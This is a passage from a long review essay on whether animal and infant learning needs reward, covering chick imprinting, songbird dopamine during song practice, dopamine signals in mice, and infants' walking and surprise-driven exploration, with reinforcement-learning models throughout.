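A blocking test would be more decisive. The closest experiment to one damaged a part of the chick's striatum in which some neurons signal the expectation of food. Damage before training severely impaired chicks' ability to learn which coloured object to peck for water, but damage before or after training had no effect on imprinting. Together with the results from the IMM, this is good evidence that imprinting does not need the system that chicks use to learn from water. It does not rule out a role for Hoffman's endorphins, which could act elsewhere.

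Other findings complicate this. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory*, a 2024 brain-imaging preprint, reports that the reward system is strongly involved in imprinting memory. But if imprinting makes an object rewarding, reward regions should respond to it afterwards, whatever drove the learning. McCabe's 2026 review also reports that DSP4, a toxin that targets the brain's noradrenaline system, impairs imprinting without affecting the inborn preference. Noradrenaline might signal reward, or it might only keep the chick alert enough to learn.

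An older experiment is harder to reconcile with Hoffman's theory. Researchers stimulated the IMM electrically for a total of five hours, giving some chicks 1.5 pulses per second and others 4.5. When the chicks later saw two lights, one flashing at each rate, they approached the one that matched their own stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas did not have this effect. The chicks had no comforting object to associate with the flashing, although the stimulation itself might have felt pleasant.

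### Computer models that imprint without reward

Bateson and Horn built a neural network that imprints without reward. One layer detects features such as colour and shape, a second learns to recognise combinations of them, and a third controls approach. A connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active and weakens when only the receiving unit is active. If the receiving unit is inactive, the connection doesn't change. This is a form of Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

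In the model, connections strengthen four times as fast as they weaken. For example, a recognition unit might start with connections of strength 0.30 from a "red" unit and a "blue" unit. If each moment in front of a red box adds 0.04 to the first connection and subtracts 0.01 from the second, their strengths after ten moments are 0.70 and 0.20. The changes depend only on which units were active together, so the model learns without reward.

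McCabe's 2019 review reports that, with suitable settings, the model acquires a preference, generalises it to similar objects and keeps it as the object's appearance gradually changes. Imprinting itself ends the model's sensitive period, and the model can still learn a discrimination task after losing its recognition layer. A second Hebbian network, by Randall O'Reilly and Mark Johnson, also reproduces limited reversal of preference and the surviving memory of the first object. The matches are impressive, but the modellers chose the settings, and both networks start with a simplified version of what the chick sees.

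Recent recordings suggest that the process is more complicated. The number of IMM neurons responding to the familiar object rises after training, falls, then reaches about three times its original level a day later. McCabe points out that a simple Hebbian group of neurons should strengthen steadily. Sleep also matters. Chicks that rested soon after training had an average preference score of 84.8, while chicks that experimenters kept disturbing during that time scored 56.2, which was not clearly different from no preference. These results count against the simplest Hebbian account, but they don't suggest that reward explains what it leaves out.

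### Artificial chicks and fish that learn from curiosity

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University, by contrast, gives simulated animals a reward. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks raised with a single object, seen from a limited range of views, learn to recognise it from new views, whereas machines typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to learn object recognition.

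In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), the group raised real chicks alone in automated chambers whose walls displayed one virtual object, and built virtual chambers for artificial chicks. On most test trials, the unfamiliar object matched the original image more closely, pixel for pixel, than the familiar object did from its new angle. A chick that had only stored a picture would therefore have chosen the wrong object. The artificial chicks chose their actions by reinforcement learning with an intrinsic reward, so the test compares real chicks with reward-based learners.

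The group's artificial fish show more clearly what such a reward can do. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, modelled an earlier experiment in which zebrafish preferred companions with the pigment pattern of the fish they had grown up with, whatever their own pattern. They raised four orange and four blue artificial fish in separate white virtual cups. Each fish saw through a simulated camera and learned to move by reinforcement learning. One network predicted what the fish would see next, and the fish's only reward was the size of the prediction error. This curiosity reward trained only the part that chose the fish's movements, while the predicting network learned by correcting its errors.

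After a million steps, McGraw and colleagues switched off learning and let each fish choose between an orange group and a blue group. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time with the group whose colour they knew. Five of the eight spent over 90% of their time there, and the other three only 55% to 63%, although all eight had the same learning algorithm. When all eight shared a tank, each stayed closer to fish of its own colour.

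A reward for surprise can lead to a preference for the familiar if learning stops. In a plain white cup, other fish are the least predictable things to look at, so each fish learns to approach them, and it keeps approaching whatever looks like them once learning stops. If learning continued, the companions would become predictable and the fish would probably go looking for something new. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) also relied on a critical period to get artificial animals to form groups. In real chicks, however, the preference for the familiar grows stronger with exposure, and they can still learn about a new object days later, so a fixed cut-off in learning describes them poorly.

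McGraw and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning with curiosity can produce this social preference, but they did not train any fish without the reward, and they leave comparisons between learning rules to future work. The Hebbian networks do not provide that comparison because they do not control a body or process raw images. A suitable comparison would use a model with the same simulated eyes and body as the artificial fish, an inborn tendency to approach moving things and a Hebbian memory for what it sees. If this model were raised in the same cup and came to prefer its own group as strongly as the artificial fish did, the curiosity reward would be unnecessary for this behaviour.

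## Songbirds that practise alone

Unlike a chick, which only has to recognise its mother, a young male zebra finch has to reproduce what he hears. He memorises the song of an adult male, often his father, and spends the next couple of months learning to sing it. He gets no food for singing it correctly, yet he may repeat it up to 10,000 times a day, according to Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation* (2025).

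*Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual timetable. The bird begins to babble at about 30 days old, sings recognisable but still highly variable syllables from about day 40, and has a fixed song by about day 90. He has typically memorised his tutor's song by day 35, before most of the practice, but memorisation and practice can overlap. In *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation*, birds that stayed with a tutor or met him again later scored 65.2 on average for similarity to his song, while birds tutored only after day 45 scored 51.7.

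Experiments on white-crowned sparrows in the 1960s showed that a young male needs both a memory of adult song and the sound of his own voice to learn to sing normally. Peter Marler and Miwako Tamura raised young males out of earshot of adult song, and they grew up to sing abnormally. Masakazu Konishi deafened other sparrows after they had heard adult song but before they had practised it, and their songs were abnormal too. These birds had a memory to copy, but they could not hear how close their attempts came to it.

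A finch knows from memory what the song should sound like, but not which muscle commands will produce it. If he could use the difference in sound to work out how to change each command, he would be learning from a correction, as the robot in the first section does when it improves its map. If he can tell only that one attempt came closer than another, he is learning from a grade, which here would be an intrinsic reward. Both kinds of learning produce much the same behaviour, so researchers have looked for the grade in the brain.

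### Dopamine and the prediction error

Much of the evidence that dopamine carries a prediction error comes from animals working for food or juice. When a monkey gets juice it did not expect, many of its dopamine neurons fire a burst. Once a cue reliably comes before the juice, the burst moves to the cue. If the juice then fails to arrive, firing drops at the moment the juice was due. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the prediction error δ of reinforcement learning behaves the same way.

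Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, looked for the same pattern in adult finches that were singing without any reward. They recorded dopamine neurons that project to Area X, a part of the basal ganglia specialised for song. A computer played a distorting sound over one syllable on about half of its renditions, chosen at random, so the bird heard a mistake he had not made. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the same syllable was left undistorted.

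A second experiment distorted one syllable 50% of the time and another 20%. Suppose a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0. The bird should expect 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second, so hearing them clean should produce errors of 0.5 and 0.2. The neurons did respond more strongly to a clean first syllable than to a clean second one, as the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) describes. The bird therefore seems to compare each attempt with how well that syllable has recently gone, as well as with the song he memorised.

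These were adults reacting to an artificial disturbance. Two research groups studied juveniles learning naturally and published their results together in *Nature* in 2025.

### Dopamine in young birds

Kasdin and colleagues measured dopamine in Area X in six young males, using a fluorescent sensor and an optical fibre. The birds lived alone from about day 47, and the recordings ran from day 61 to day 100. The isolation also tested whether song practice depends on reward from listeners, and the birds' songs still developed without it.

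For each rendition of 25 syllables, the researchers measured whether it was closer to the bird's own eventual adult version than the previous 11 renditions were on average. For 24 of the 25 syllables, dopamine rose after the 10% of renditions that had improved most, and for all 25 it fell after the worst 10%.

The dopamine data fitted a prediction error better than a measure of distance from the target, because dopamine depended positively on the current rendition and negatively on earlier ones. Suppose a rendition has a similarity of 0.7 to the adult syllable. If the recent average is 0.6, the prediction error is +0.1. A few weeks later, when the average has reached 0.8, the same rendition gives an error of −0.1. A signal that measured only distance from the target would be the same on both days.

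Measuring quality against the bird's own adult song risks being circular. If dopamine strengthens whatever it happens to follow, the adult song will end up close to the renditions that had high dopamine, even if dopamine has nothing to do with the tutor. Kasdin and colleagues partly answer this by showing that when a bird was adding a sound from the tutor's syllable to his own, renditions with the sound had more dopamine than those without it.

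They also tested whether dopamine predicts how the song will change. In each block of 150 renditions, they identified the acoustic change that correlated most strongly with dopamine. For one syllable, this might be a rise in pitch combined with a shorter ending. Over the next 600 renditions, the song moved in that direction on average, and more than it did in shuffled data. It had already been moving that way before the block, but significantly less.

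Prediction doesn't establish causation, and the paper says that experiments raising or lowering dopamine for particular syllables are still needed to show that it plays a causal role. Vikram Gadagkar, who led the work, made a stronger claim in the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025), calling it the first demonstration that learning natural behaviours during development is "an internally motivated process mediated by dopamine", but the paper's wording is safer to rely on. A later *Author Correction* fixed a file-conversion error that had affected 15.9% of the audio data, without changing the conclusions.

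### Blocking dopamine during practice

Other experiments did interfere with dopamine. Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, studied the same part of the basal ganglia and also found that dopamine tracked the quality of each rendition. They judged quality by a different method, which Qi describes in the doctoral thesis behind the article, *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning* (2024). They trained a neural network to estimate a bird's age from a single syllable, and counted a rendition as an improvement if it sounded older than the bird's recent singing.

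Qi then used a probe to deliver a drug that blocks one of the main types of dopamine receptor in this region. The birds' songs matured more slowly, but the acoustic features of individual syllables did not change. The birds sang as much as before, so the slower learning was not due to less practice.

Hisey, Kearney and Mooney (2018), in *A common neural circuit mechanism for internally guided and externally reinforced forms*, had already found that juveniles did not come to sound more like their tutor if they lost the dopamine neurons projecting to this region, or if a drug blocked the same type of receptor over a long period. In adults, they used a distorting noise to teach birds to change the pitch of a syllable, and the same two interventions reduced that learning. In place of the noise, stimulating the dopamine fibres with light whenever a syllable was high taught the bird to sing it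 higher, and suppressing them had the opposite effect. This is a substitution test, because the experimenters changed which pitch triggered the signal and the birds changed their pitch accordingly.

When Qi blocked receptors in the same region for acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, learning also slowed without any drop in singing. But acetylcholine did not track changes in quality from one rendition to the next. A chemical can therefore be necessary for song learning without tracking how good the song is, so the case for reward depends on both the recordings and the blocking experiments.

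A model by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg, which Qi's thesis describes, explains how a grade could change a song. Neurons in a brain area called HVC mark the time within the song by firing at particular moments, and another area, LMAN, adds random variation. Suppose LMAN pushes the pitch up 40 milliseconds into a syllable. A neuron in the basal ganglia receives signals from both areas, and the combination leaves a temporary tag on its connection from HVC. If the result sounds closer to the tutor's song, dopamine rises and strengthens the tagged connection, and if it sounds worse, dopamine falls and the connection weakens. After many renditions in which the higher pitch improves the song, the timing signal alone pushes the pitch up at 40 milliseconds.

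Part of this learning system runs without reward. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) silenced LMAN in young finches, and the birds' songs quickly became much less variable. Roitblat's objection that rewards select among alternatives but do not create them applies well here, because a dedicated circuit produces the alternatives. But the choice among them appears to depend on an intrinsic reward.

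Dopamine's role may be more complicated. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, a preprint from July, found that brief releases of dopamine shift towards the beginning of the song as it matures. When they suppressed dopamine signalling at the start of song in adults, the song gradually and severely deteriorated. The shift resembles the way a monkey's dopamine response moves from the juice to the cue that predicts it. But a signal at the start of a song cannot be an evaluation of the performance that follows.

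### How the tutor's song gets into memory

A bird's attempts at song can be graded as better or worse during practice, but he makes no attempts to grade while he listens to a tutor. Tanaka, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behavior* that dopamine is nevertheless involved in this listening stage. They started from the observation that young finches readily copy adults they interact with, but not songs they hear passively.

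A singing tutor excites dopamine neurons in the pupil's periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region separate from the one that supplies Area X. These neurons release dopamine in HVC, where it helps to form the memory of the song. The same song from a loudspeaker does not excite them, according to a Tohoku University press release (2018). When Tanaka and colleagues blocked dopamine signalling in HVC during tutoring, the pupils did not copy the tutor. Pupils did copy a song from a loudspeaker when the researchers triggered dopamine release as it played, and Univ Journal reports that HVC afterwards responded to that song.

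The memorising phase therefore fails the blocking test in the sense that learning stops without dopamine. But dopamine could be acting as a gate that lets HVC store whatever song the bird is hearing. It would then determine whether the bird learns a song, but not which song he learns. A gate of this kind is not a reward, so memorising would be a good example of architecture-based learning, triggered by a live adult singing nearby.

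A reward theorist could answer that a tutor's company is pleasant and that dopamine marks his song as good, much as Hoffman thought a duckling comes to value the colour of a comforting object. The loudspeaker experiment cannot show whether dopamine opens a gate or marks the song as good, because releasing dopamine artificially would do both.

The reward and gate explanations make different predictions about a tutor the pupil fully expects. If dopamine in HVC is a reward prediction error, it should shrink as the tutor's visits become predictable, and a drop below the normal level should make the pupil less likely to copy the song playing at that moment. If dopamine is a gate for memory, its release could be just as strong on the twentieth visit as on the first, and blocking it would leave the pupil with no memory of the song rather than a tendency to avoid it. Until somebody measures this,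 the gate is the simpler explanation, because it accounts for the results without assuming that dopamine ranks one song above another.

Other findings point to a filter on what the bird stores. *Neural circuit for social authentication in song learning* describes a circuit that uses noradrenaline, another messenger, to check that the song comes from a live tutor, but does not settle whether this helps to form the long-term memory. Dopamine may also affect how closely a pupil listens. In the 2021 study of tutoring age, *A memory-driven auditory program*, nine young finches approached more attentively after an injection of nomifensine, a drug that increases dopamine signalling. Birds that approached more tended to copy better. Attention could increase learning without any grading, but the birds might equally have approached because they found the song rewarding.

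The brain is also partly prepared for the memory before the bird hears a tutor. According to the review *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong*, HVC produces sequences of activity even in birds that have never had a tutor. Once the bird hears a tutor, these sequences become tied to the new song.

### Dopamine that carries no value

The gate reading assumes that dopamine can do something other than signal reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for this in mice. The researchers trained thirsty mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of tones, and go left or right for water depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rearmost part of a large structure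 in the basal ganglia, and compared it with dopamine in the ventral striatum, where it signals reward.

Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording. It barely responded to water, and a larger or smaller drink than usual made no significant difference. It also shrank as the mouse learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar sound replaced the usual tones. Greenstreet and colleagues concluded that it is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and how strongly the situation predicted that it would do it:

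action prediction error = a − p

Here a is 1 for the action the mouse takes, and p is the predicted probability of that action. If a mouse hears low tones and goes left when p is 0.5, the error is 0.5. After long practice, p might be 0.9 and the error 0.1. Whether there is water at the port affects neither number. Each error strengthens the link between the sound and the action, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat the action when it hears that sound.

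The researchers tested whether mice learn from this signal. In nine mice, they destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum. These mice learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy than five controls, although they moved between the ports just as quickly. In other mice, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum during choices towards one side. The mice developed a bias towards that side over the session, but single stimulations did not shift their choices towards either side. The mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it felt neither good nor bad.

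Other laboratories found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as puffs of air and loud noises, and proposed instead that it signals errors in predicting danger. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice, so they cannot dismiss this explanation. They suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals. Stimulation in their experiments had no detectable aversive effect, which is some evidence that threat does not explain the learning they saw.

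Their computer model shows a limit of value-free learning. A learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it started by choosing at random and then repeated its random choices. A learner with only reward mastered it, and one with both systems mastered it faster. So the learning rule in the tail contains no reward, but it stores useful habits only after reward has made the right actions common. This supports Sloman's weaker claim about learning but gives little support to his stronger conjecture.

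Dopamine can also signal errors in predicting events that do not matter to the animal. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats as they learned that one neutral cue followed another. The release correlated with errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later with errors in predicting reward. The rats' learning about neutral cues resembles latent learning in an unrewarded maze. Finding dopamine release during such learning would therefore not show that reward was driving it.

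The recordings make it unlikely that dopamine in the finch's Area X is value-free too. An action prediction error should be large for any unusual rendition, whether good or bad, but dopamine rose after good renditions and fell after bad ones. In the distortion experiment, dopamine changed even though the bird sang the syllable normally and only the sound he heard was different. Both results fit a signal of how good the song sounded much better than a signal of what the bird did.

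### Why one reward may not be enough for a bird

Even if reward trains the song, something still has to make the bird practise. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay with the same title as Glukhov's, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) argues that a single reward cannot easily do both. He imagines designing a bird to become a good singer, and supposes that its brain can already judge how good a song sounds.

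A reward that gets a young songbird to practise and also teaches him to sing well is hard to design. Suppose an hour of foraging gives a reward of 0.5 and an hour of singing gives a reward equal to the quality of the song, which is 0.1 for a beginner and 0.9 for an expert. The beginner goes foraging and never improves, while the expert keeps singing although he has little left to learn. If worse songs are rewarded more, the beginner practises, but the reward also teaches him to sing badly. If improvement is rewarded instead, a bird that improves by 0.01 an hour gets almost no reward for practising, even when practice is the best thing he could do.

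An ideal reward learner could resolve the dilemma by giving up food now to sing well later. But a young finch has never sung well, so he cannot have learned from experience how much that is worth. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the limits of real learners, as did the benefit of extra rewards in the simulations by Sorg and colleagues.

Byrnes's solution is to use separate signals. The part of the brain that controls the details of singing gets more reward for a better song, and the part that decides between singing and foraging gets a signal that makes practice more attractive when the song is poor. He says that songbirds evolved this solution, citing work by Fee and Goldberg. Separate signals are anatomically plausible. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* describes growing evidence that different regions of the striatum receive different dopamine signals,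 although neuroscientists long assumed that dopamine neurons broadcast one teaching signal throughout it.

The evidence on when finches practise is less specific. In *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021) found that preventing finches from singing for a while made them more motivated to sing alone afterwards, and that dopamine regulates this motivation. The motivation grows with deprivation, as hunger does, so something other than the quality of the last song affects the decision to sing. Byrnes's design requires a bird to find practice more attractive because his song is poor, and the study does not show this.

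One pathway can also change what it responds to. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) reported that males' dopamine signals shifted towards social feedback when they sang to a female, whose response may matter more then than a flawless song. A brain might therefore meet some competing needs by retuning a single signal. This would not remove the conflict in Byrnes's example, where the bird needs, during the same bout of practice, both to grade his singing and to decide whether to continue.

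Byrnes objects to Silver and colleagues, and his argument does count against the idea that one reward trains the whole brain. He expects them to reply that a learner with several parts and signals is still a reinforcement learner, just a more sophisticated one. That reply is reasonable for song practice, because both of Byrnes's signals are rewards and each would train its own circuit. His argument therefore supports a version of the reward account with several rewards, close to the one Vamplew and colleagues proposed, but does not directly support Sloman. Byrnes comes closer to Sloman when he says that low-level perception seems to learn purely by prediction, without reward.

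The finch's memory of his tutor is much closer to Sloman's copying machine. The young finch stores a song and later tries to reproduce it, although he can hardly know that it will attract a mate. The memory then sets the standard for the reward that guides his practice. *Correctness is its own reward*, a 2025 modelling paper, starts from the problem that a bird without external rewards has to construct his own reward function from the song he remembers.

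This reverses the usual order, in which an animal takes up a goal because it expects a reward. The finch acquires the goal first, and an attempt is rewarding only because it comes closer to that goal. Memorising the tutor's song is at least as important to later learning as practising it, because without the memory the bird has nothing to compare his practice with.

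## Infants who walk, play and copy

A young finch practises to match a song he has memorised. Infants also practise walking for months, but their target is less clear. Researchers cannot experimentally disable the dopamine system in toddlers, so most of the evidence comes from observing children.

### Walking with nowhere to go

The psychologist Karen Adolph and her group at New York University have measured how much practice infants get. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) reports that 12- to 19-month-olds averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play.

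Psychologists long assumed that infants did most of this walking to reach a goal, such as an attractive toy across the room. As in the charger example, reaching the toy would give a reward, and value would spread back to the steps that led there. An infant who learned this way should walk less and less in a room with nothing to reach, just as the robot's values fall once somebody disconnects the charger.

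In *It's the Journey, Not the Destination*, Hoch, O'Grady and Adolph (2018) watched 15-month-olds in a room full of toys that encourage walking, such as a stroller and a ball, and in a room with no toys. Caregivers were present but did not interact with the infants. To the researchers' surprise, infants walked the same amount in both rooms. We would expect this if a mechanism simply generates movement whenever there is space to move.

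The toys changed how the infants walked. In the room with toys, infants visited more places, spent less time within reach of their caregiver and took more steps at a time as the session went on. In the empty room, they took fewer and fewer steps at a time and kept covering the same ground. That decline looks like fading interest, and a mechanism that only generated steps would not explain it.

Many walks also seem to end nowhere in particular. According to *Increasing the cost of movement*, a conference poster, about 60% of infants' walks do not end near a toy, a caregiver or something to climb. Infants are also as likely to stop after five steps as after fifty. If an infant stops with a fixed probability p after each step, the chance of taking at least n more steps is always

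(1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of stopping at each step is p = 0.1, the chance of taking at least five more steps is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, whether the infant has just set off or has already taken fifty steps. An infant crossing the room for a toy should instead keep walking until reaching it. Walks to many destinations at different distances could together produce a similar pattern, but then most walks would end at a destination.

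Some infant behaviour is clearly aimed at something. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors* followed infants from sitting to walking and found that they directed more of their behaviour at particular targets as they became mobile.

How much infants move also depends on the kind of toy. Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues (2024), in *Variations in Infants' Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion*, observed 40 infants with two sets of toys. With toys such as a stroller, a broom and a big ball, infants spent 47% of the time in motion when they played alone and 45% when they played with a caregiver. With toys such as a xylophone and a shape sorter, they spent 31% of the time in motion alone and only 14% with a caregiver. So a motive to move, whether produced by a mechanism or an intrinsic reward, would have to compete with other motives, such as getting a block through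 a hole. When infants moved around with the first set of toys, they usually had one in hand, so they used the toys more as things to walk with than as destinations.

### Why falls change so little

A penalty for falling could stop an infant from practising. Suppose each step gives a reward of 0.05 and each fall a penalty of 5. An infant who falls once every 139 steps receives an average of 0.05 − 5/139 ≈ 0.014 per step, so walking is just worthwhile. A beginner who falls once every 20 steps receives an average of 0.05 − 5/20 = −0.2 per step. A beginner who learned only from this reward would give up before walking well enough to benefit.

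Real infants behave as if the penalty for falling were close to zero. In one set of videos, 138 infants fell 563 times and fussed after only 4% of the falls. Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Walking and falling* that infants typically return to play within two seconds, walk as much after a fall as before it, and do not avoid the objects or places involved. Because infants are short, light and slow, their falls involve about an eighteenth of the energy they would at adult size and speed. Cole and Adolph suggest that the design of infancy may make errors trivial. Evolution could have done this through the body or by giving the brain a low penalty for falling, and either would be compatible with reward-based learning.

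Infants can learn from falls that have a consistent, visible cause. In *Learning From Falling* (2006), children aged 15 to 39 months and adults walked into a foam pit with distinctive markings. Some children in every age group needed several falls before they avoided it, though more of the older ones learned after a single fall. Ossmy and colleagues describe later work in which infants who had fallen repeatedly into such a pit touched it more, hesitated longer and then avoided it or found another way across. In ordinary play, most falls happen because infants' legs give way or they trip over their own feet, so the cause is seldom anything in the room. An infant could record that the foam pit's marked surface gives way and plan a route around it, as the robot in the first section could with its map, so even the foam pit results do not establish that a penalty causes the learning.

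A theory of learning also has to explain why infants who already crawl well start to walk. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* reports that new walkers cover more ground, and cover it faster, than experienced crawlers while falling about as often, and suggests that this advantage motivates infants to switch. A reward learner could switch for that reason, but comparing crawlers with walkers does not show that any infant noticed the advantage. Infants also sometimes insist on walking when it is plainly worse. In one experiment, an adult placed new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope. Weeks earlier, as experienced crawlers, they had slid safely down such slopes. Now, about half the time, they stood up, walked over the edge and fell, and an experimenter had to catch them. If they had still been using a learned value for sliding down from that position, they should have stayed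 on their hands and knees.

### A robot that learned better without a penalty

An infant learns to walk only once, so observation cannot show whether a low penalty for falling helps infants learn. Ossmy and colleagues therefore varied the penalty in a simulated two-legged robot. They turned the paths of 75 infants into five one-hour training routes and ran 12,500 simulations. The robot walked to a series of destinations along these routes and received reward for the distance it covered towards each one, with a bonus for arriving early. The penalty for a fall was 0, 2.5, 5, 10 or 500 points. Learning adjusted 24 settings of the robot's gait, such as its maximum step length.

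The robot walked farthest and improved most with no penalty, both on the route it had trained on and on new ones. It did worst with a penalty of 500. In most comparisons, a lower penalty helped more on the new routes than on the familiar one, which matters because walking has to work on different floors and in different shoes.

The researchers scored the finished walk with the standard penalty of 5 for falls, but the robot scored best after training with a reward that had no penalty for falls. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated creatures, where the best reward to learn from differed from the measure of success.

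The experiment does not show that a robot or an infant could learn to walk without any reward. Every simulation rewarded the robot for reaching destinations, and a fall still reduced that reward by taking up time. The robot also always had a destination, whereas the infants whose paths it followed may often have had none. Ossmy and colleagues think a low penalty keeps infants motivated to practise. The robot could become more cautious, but it had to keep following its route and could not stop to play with something else.

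### Whether walking is its own reward

An intrinsic reward for movement would explain most of these results. In two of the five basic runs by Kanagawa and Doya, simulated creatures evolved to find movement rewarding even though it used energy. An infant with such a reward would walk in an empty room, stop almost anywhere and get up quickly after a fall. The walking experiments are removal tests, which cannot rule out a reward of this kind.

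A more specific proposal is that infants are rewarded for getting better at walking, which could explain why they make things difficult for themselves. Ossmy and colleagues observe that as soon as infants can walk across a floor, they try to run, spin, and walk up and down raised surfaces, and that they fall more often as a result. A reward for reaching places would not favour spinning on the way, and a penalty for falling would discourage it. A reward for improvement would favour harder movements such as running, because a competent walker has little left to learn from walking on a flat floor. But Sloman's copying mechanism could produce similar variety by altering what it copies, so infants' preference for difficulty is not decisive evidence for such a reward.

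A reward for progress should fade once walking becomes routine. Hoch and colleagues found that, with the toys suited to moving around, infants spent about 2 percentage points more time in motion for each extra month of walking experience. The more experienced infants also took faster and longer steps, so they may still have been making progress, which weakens this as evidence against a progress reward. Following the same children until their gait stopped improving would be more informative. Plain walking should then decline if progress was the reward, but not if a mechanism generates the movement.

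Researchers have also made walking more tiring. For the poster on the cost of movement, they dressed 14-month-olds in a snowsuit loaded with 15% of their body weight. Infants who weighed effort against benefit might give up aimless walking first. In preliminary results from seven infants, five spent less time moving, as expected, but five also headed for a destination on a smaller share of their walks. The sample is too small to support a conclusion, and walks to a destination may be longer and therefore more tiring.

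The poster describes much of this behaviour as "movement for the sake of movement", which may well be accurate but does not explain what makes an infant get up and walk. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, argue that psychology relies too heavily on explanations of this kind. Their main example is the need for competence, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from Robert White's work. Psychologists use this need to explain why monkeys work at puzzles, why people study a subject for years and why both explore. Murayama and Jach call it a black box because it is supposed to cause all this behaviour, but nobody specifies how. It works like a little person inside the head, whose own motivation would also need explaining.

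Roitblat objected that the reward hypothesis is circular, comparing it to explaining opium's effects by its sleep-inducing power. Murayama and Jach have a different objection to the need for competence. They accept that it makes useful predictions, including about behaviour that was not part of the original observations, but object that nobody has specified what it consists of, so nobody can say where one need ends and another begins. For example, a researcher testing whether satisfying the need for competence improves children's maths results might want to hold self-esteem constant. But self-esteem could be part of the need, in which case holding it constant would make no sense.

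Murayama and Jach would instead look for the computations that turn what a person perceives and remembers into action, as one could for a robot. They think people notice regularities in their own behaviour and feelings and make sense of them by supposing a motivation. In their view, this motivation is a product of the underlying computations and not the original cause of the behaviour.

This suits Sloman, who described his machine part by part, but it suits reinforcement learning equally well, since its learning rules are also explicit. It is a problem for looser versions of both accounts. Saying that infants find walking rewarding doesn't explain the behavior without specifying what triggers the reward and what the reward changes, and the same is true of saying that a mechanism makes them walk without specifying what starts and stops it. A fixed chance of stopping after each step is a definite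 rule, but it covers only a small part of what infants do and doesn't explain how their walking improves.

### Objects that seem to break physical laws

Experiments on surprise can control the trigger more closely. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested 110 infants aged 11 months. Each infant saw an object either behave normally or seem to break a basic physical rule. *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, a later study that drew on this work, gives the example of an object that disappears behind one screen and reappears from behind another some distance away. The infants could then play with the object they had seen or with new ones. Those who had seen a surprising event explored the object from it more, and learned a new property of it more readily, than those who had seen a matching ordinary event.

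The infants' actions depended on what had surprised them. According to Smithsonian Magazine, infants banged a toy car if they had seen it apparently pass through a wall, and picked it up and dropped it if they had seen it apparently roll over a gap without falling. Aimee Stahl compares this to scientists testing hypotheses. In a Johns Hopkins University press release by Rosen, she says the infants' behaviours are "not merely reflexive responses" to novelty.

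A copying mechanism like Sloman's could produce the same actions with less reasoning. Suppose it puts "the car goes through something solid" into the infant's store of desires. An infant trying to make that happen would push the car against a hard surface, which looks like banging. An infant who wanted the car to stay in the air would let go of it, which looks like dropping. The infant would find out whether the car was solid or could float, without intending to test either.

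But a mechanism that copied every recent event would also have made infants bang the car after seeing a wall stop it. Infants explored less after ordinary events, so if copying is responsible, it must favour surprising events. A designer could add that preference as a fixed rule, and the mechanism would still learn without reward.

*Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* points out that expected and unexpected events must look different in some way, and that psychologists still disagree about whether distinctive visual features alone could explain why infants look longer at some of them. Visual novelty might draw an infant to the car, but it does not readily explain why some infants bang it and others drop it. The effect of surprise on learning may extend beyond physical objects. The Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning*, a list of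 papers from Lisa Feigenson's laboratory, includes a 2025 paper on how violations of social expectations enhance infants' learning.

### Surprise or progress

The usual reward-based reply is that infants are curious and that curiosity tracks learning progress, roughly how fast their predictions are improving. A surprising object reveals a bad prediction, so it offers a chance to improve. But when an infant first bangs the car, they have not yet made any progress with it. They would have to expect progress because surprising things had been worth exploring before, and an 11-month-old has had time to learn that. Alternatively, the reward could respond to surprise itself, which would require no earlier experience of progress.

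Surprise might also improve learning without being a reward. It could briefly make the brain more ready to store whatever comes next, as dopamine may do when a finch listens to his tutor. That would explain why infants learned a new property of the surprising object more readily, even if nothing evaluated their actions.

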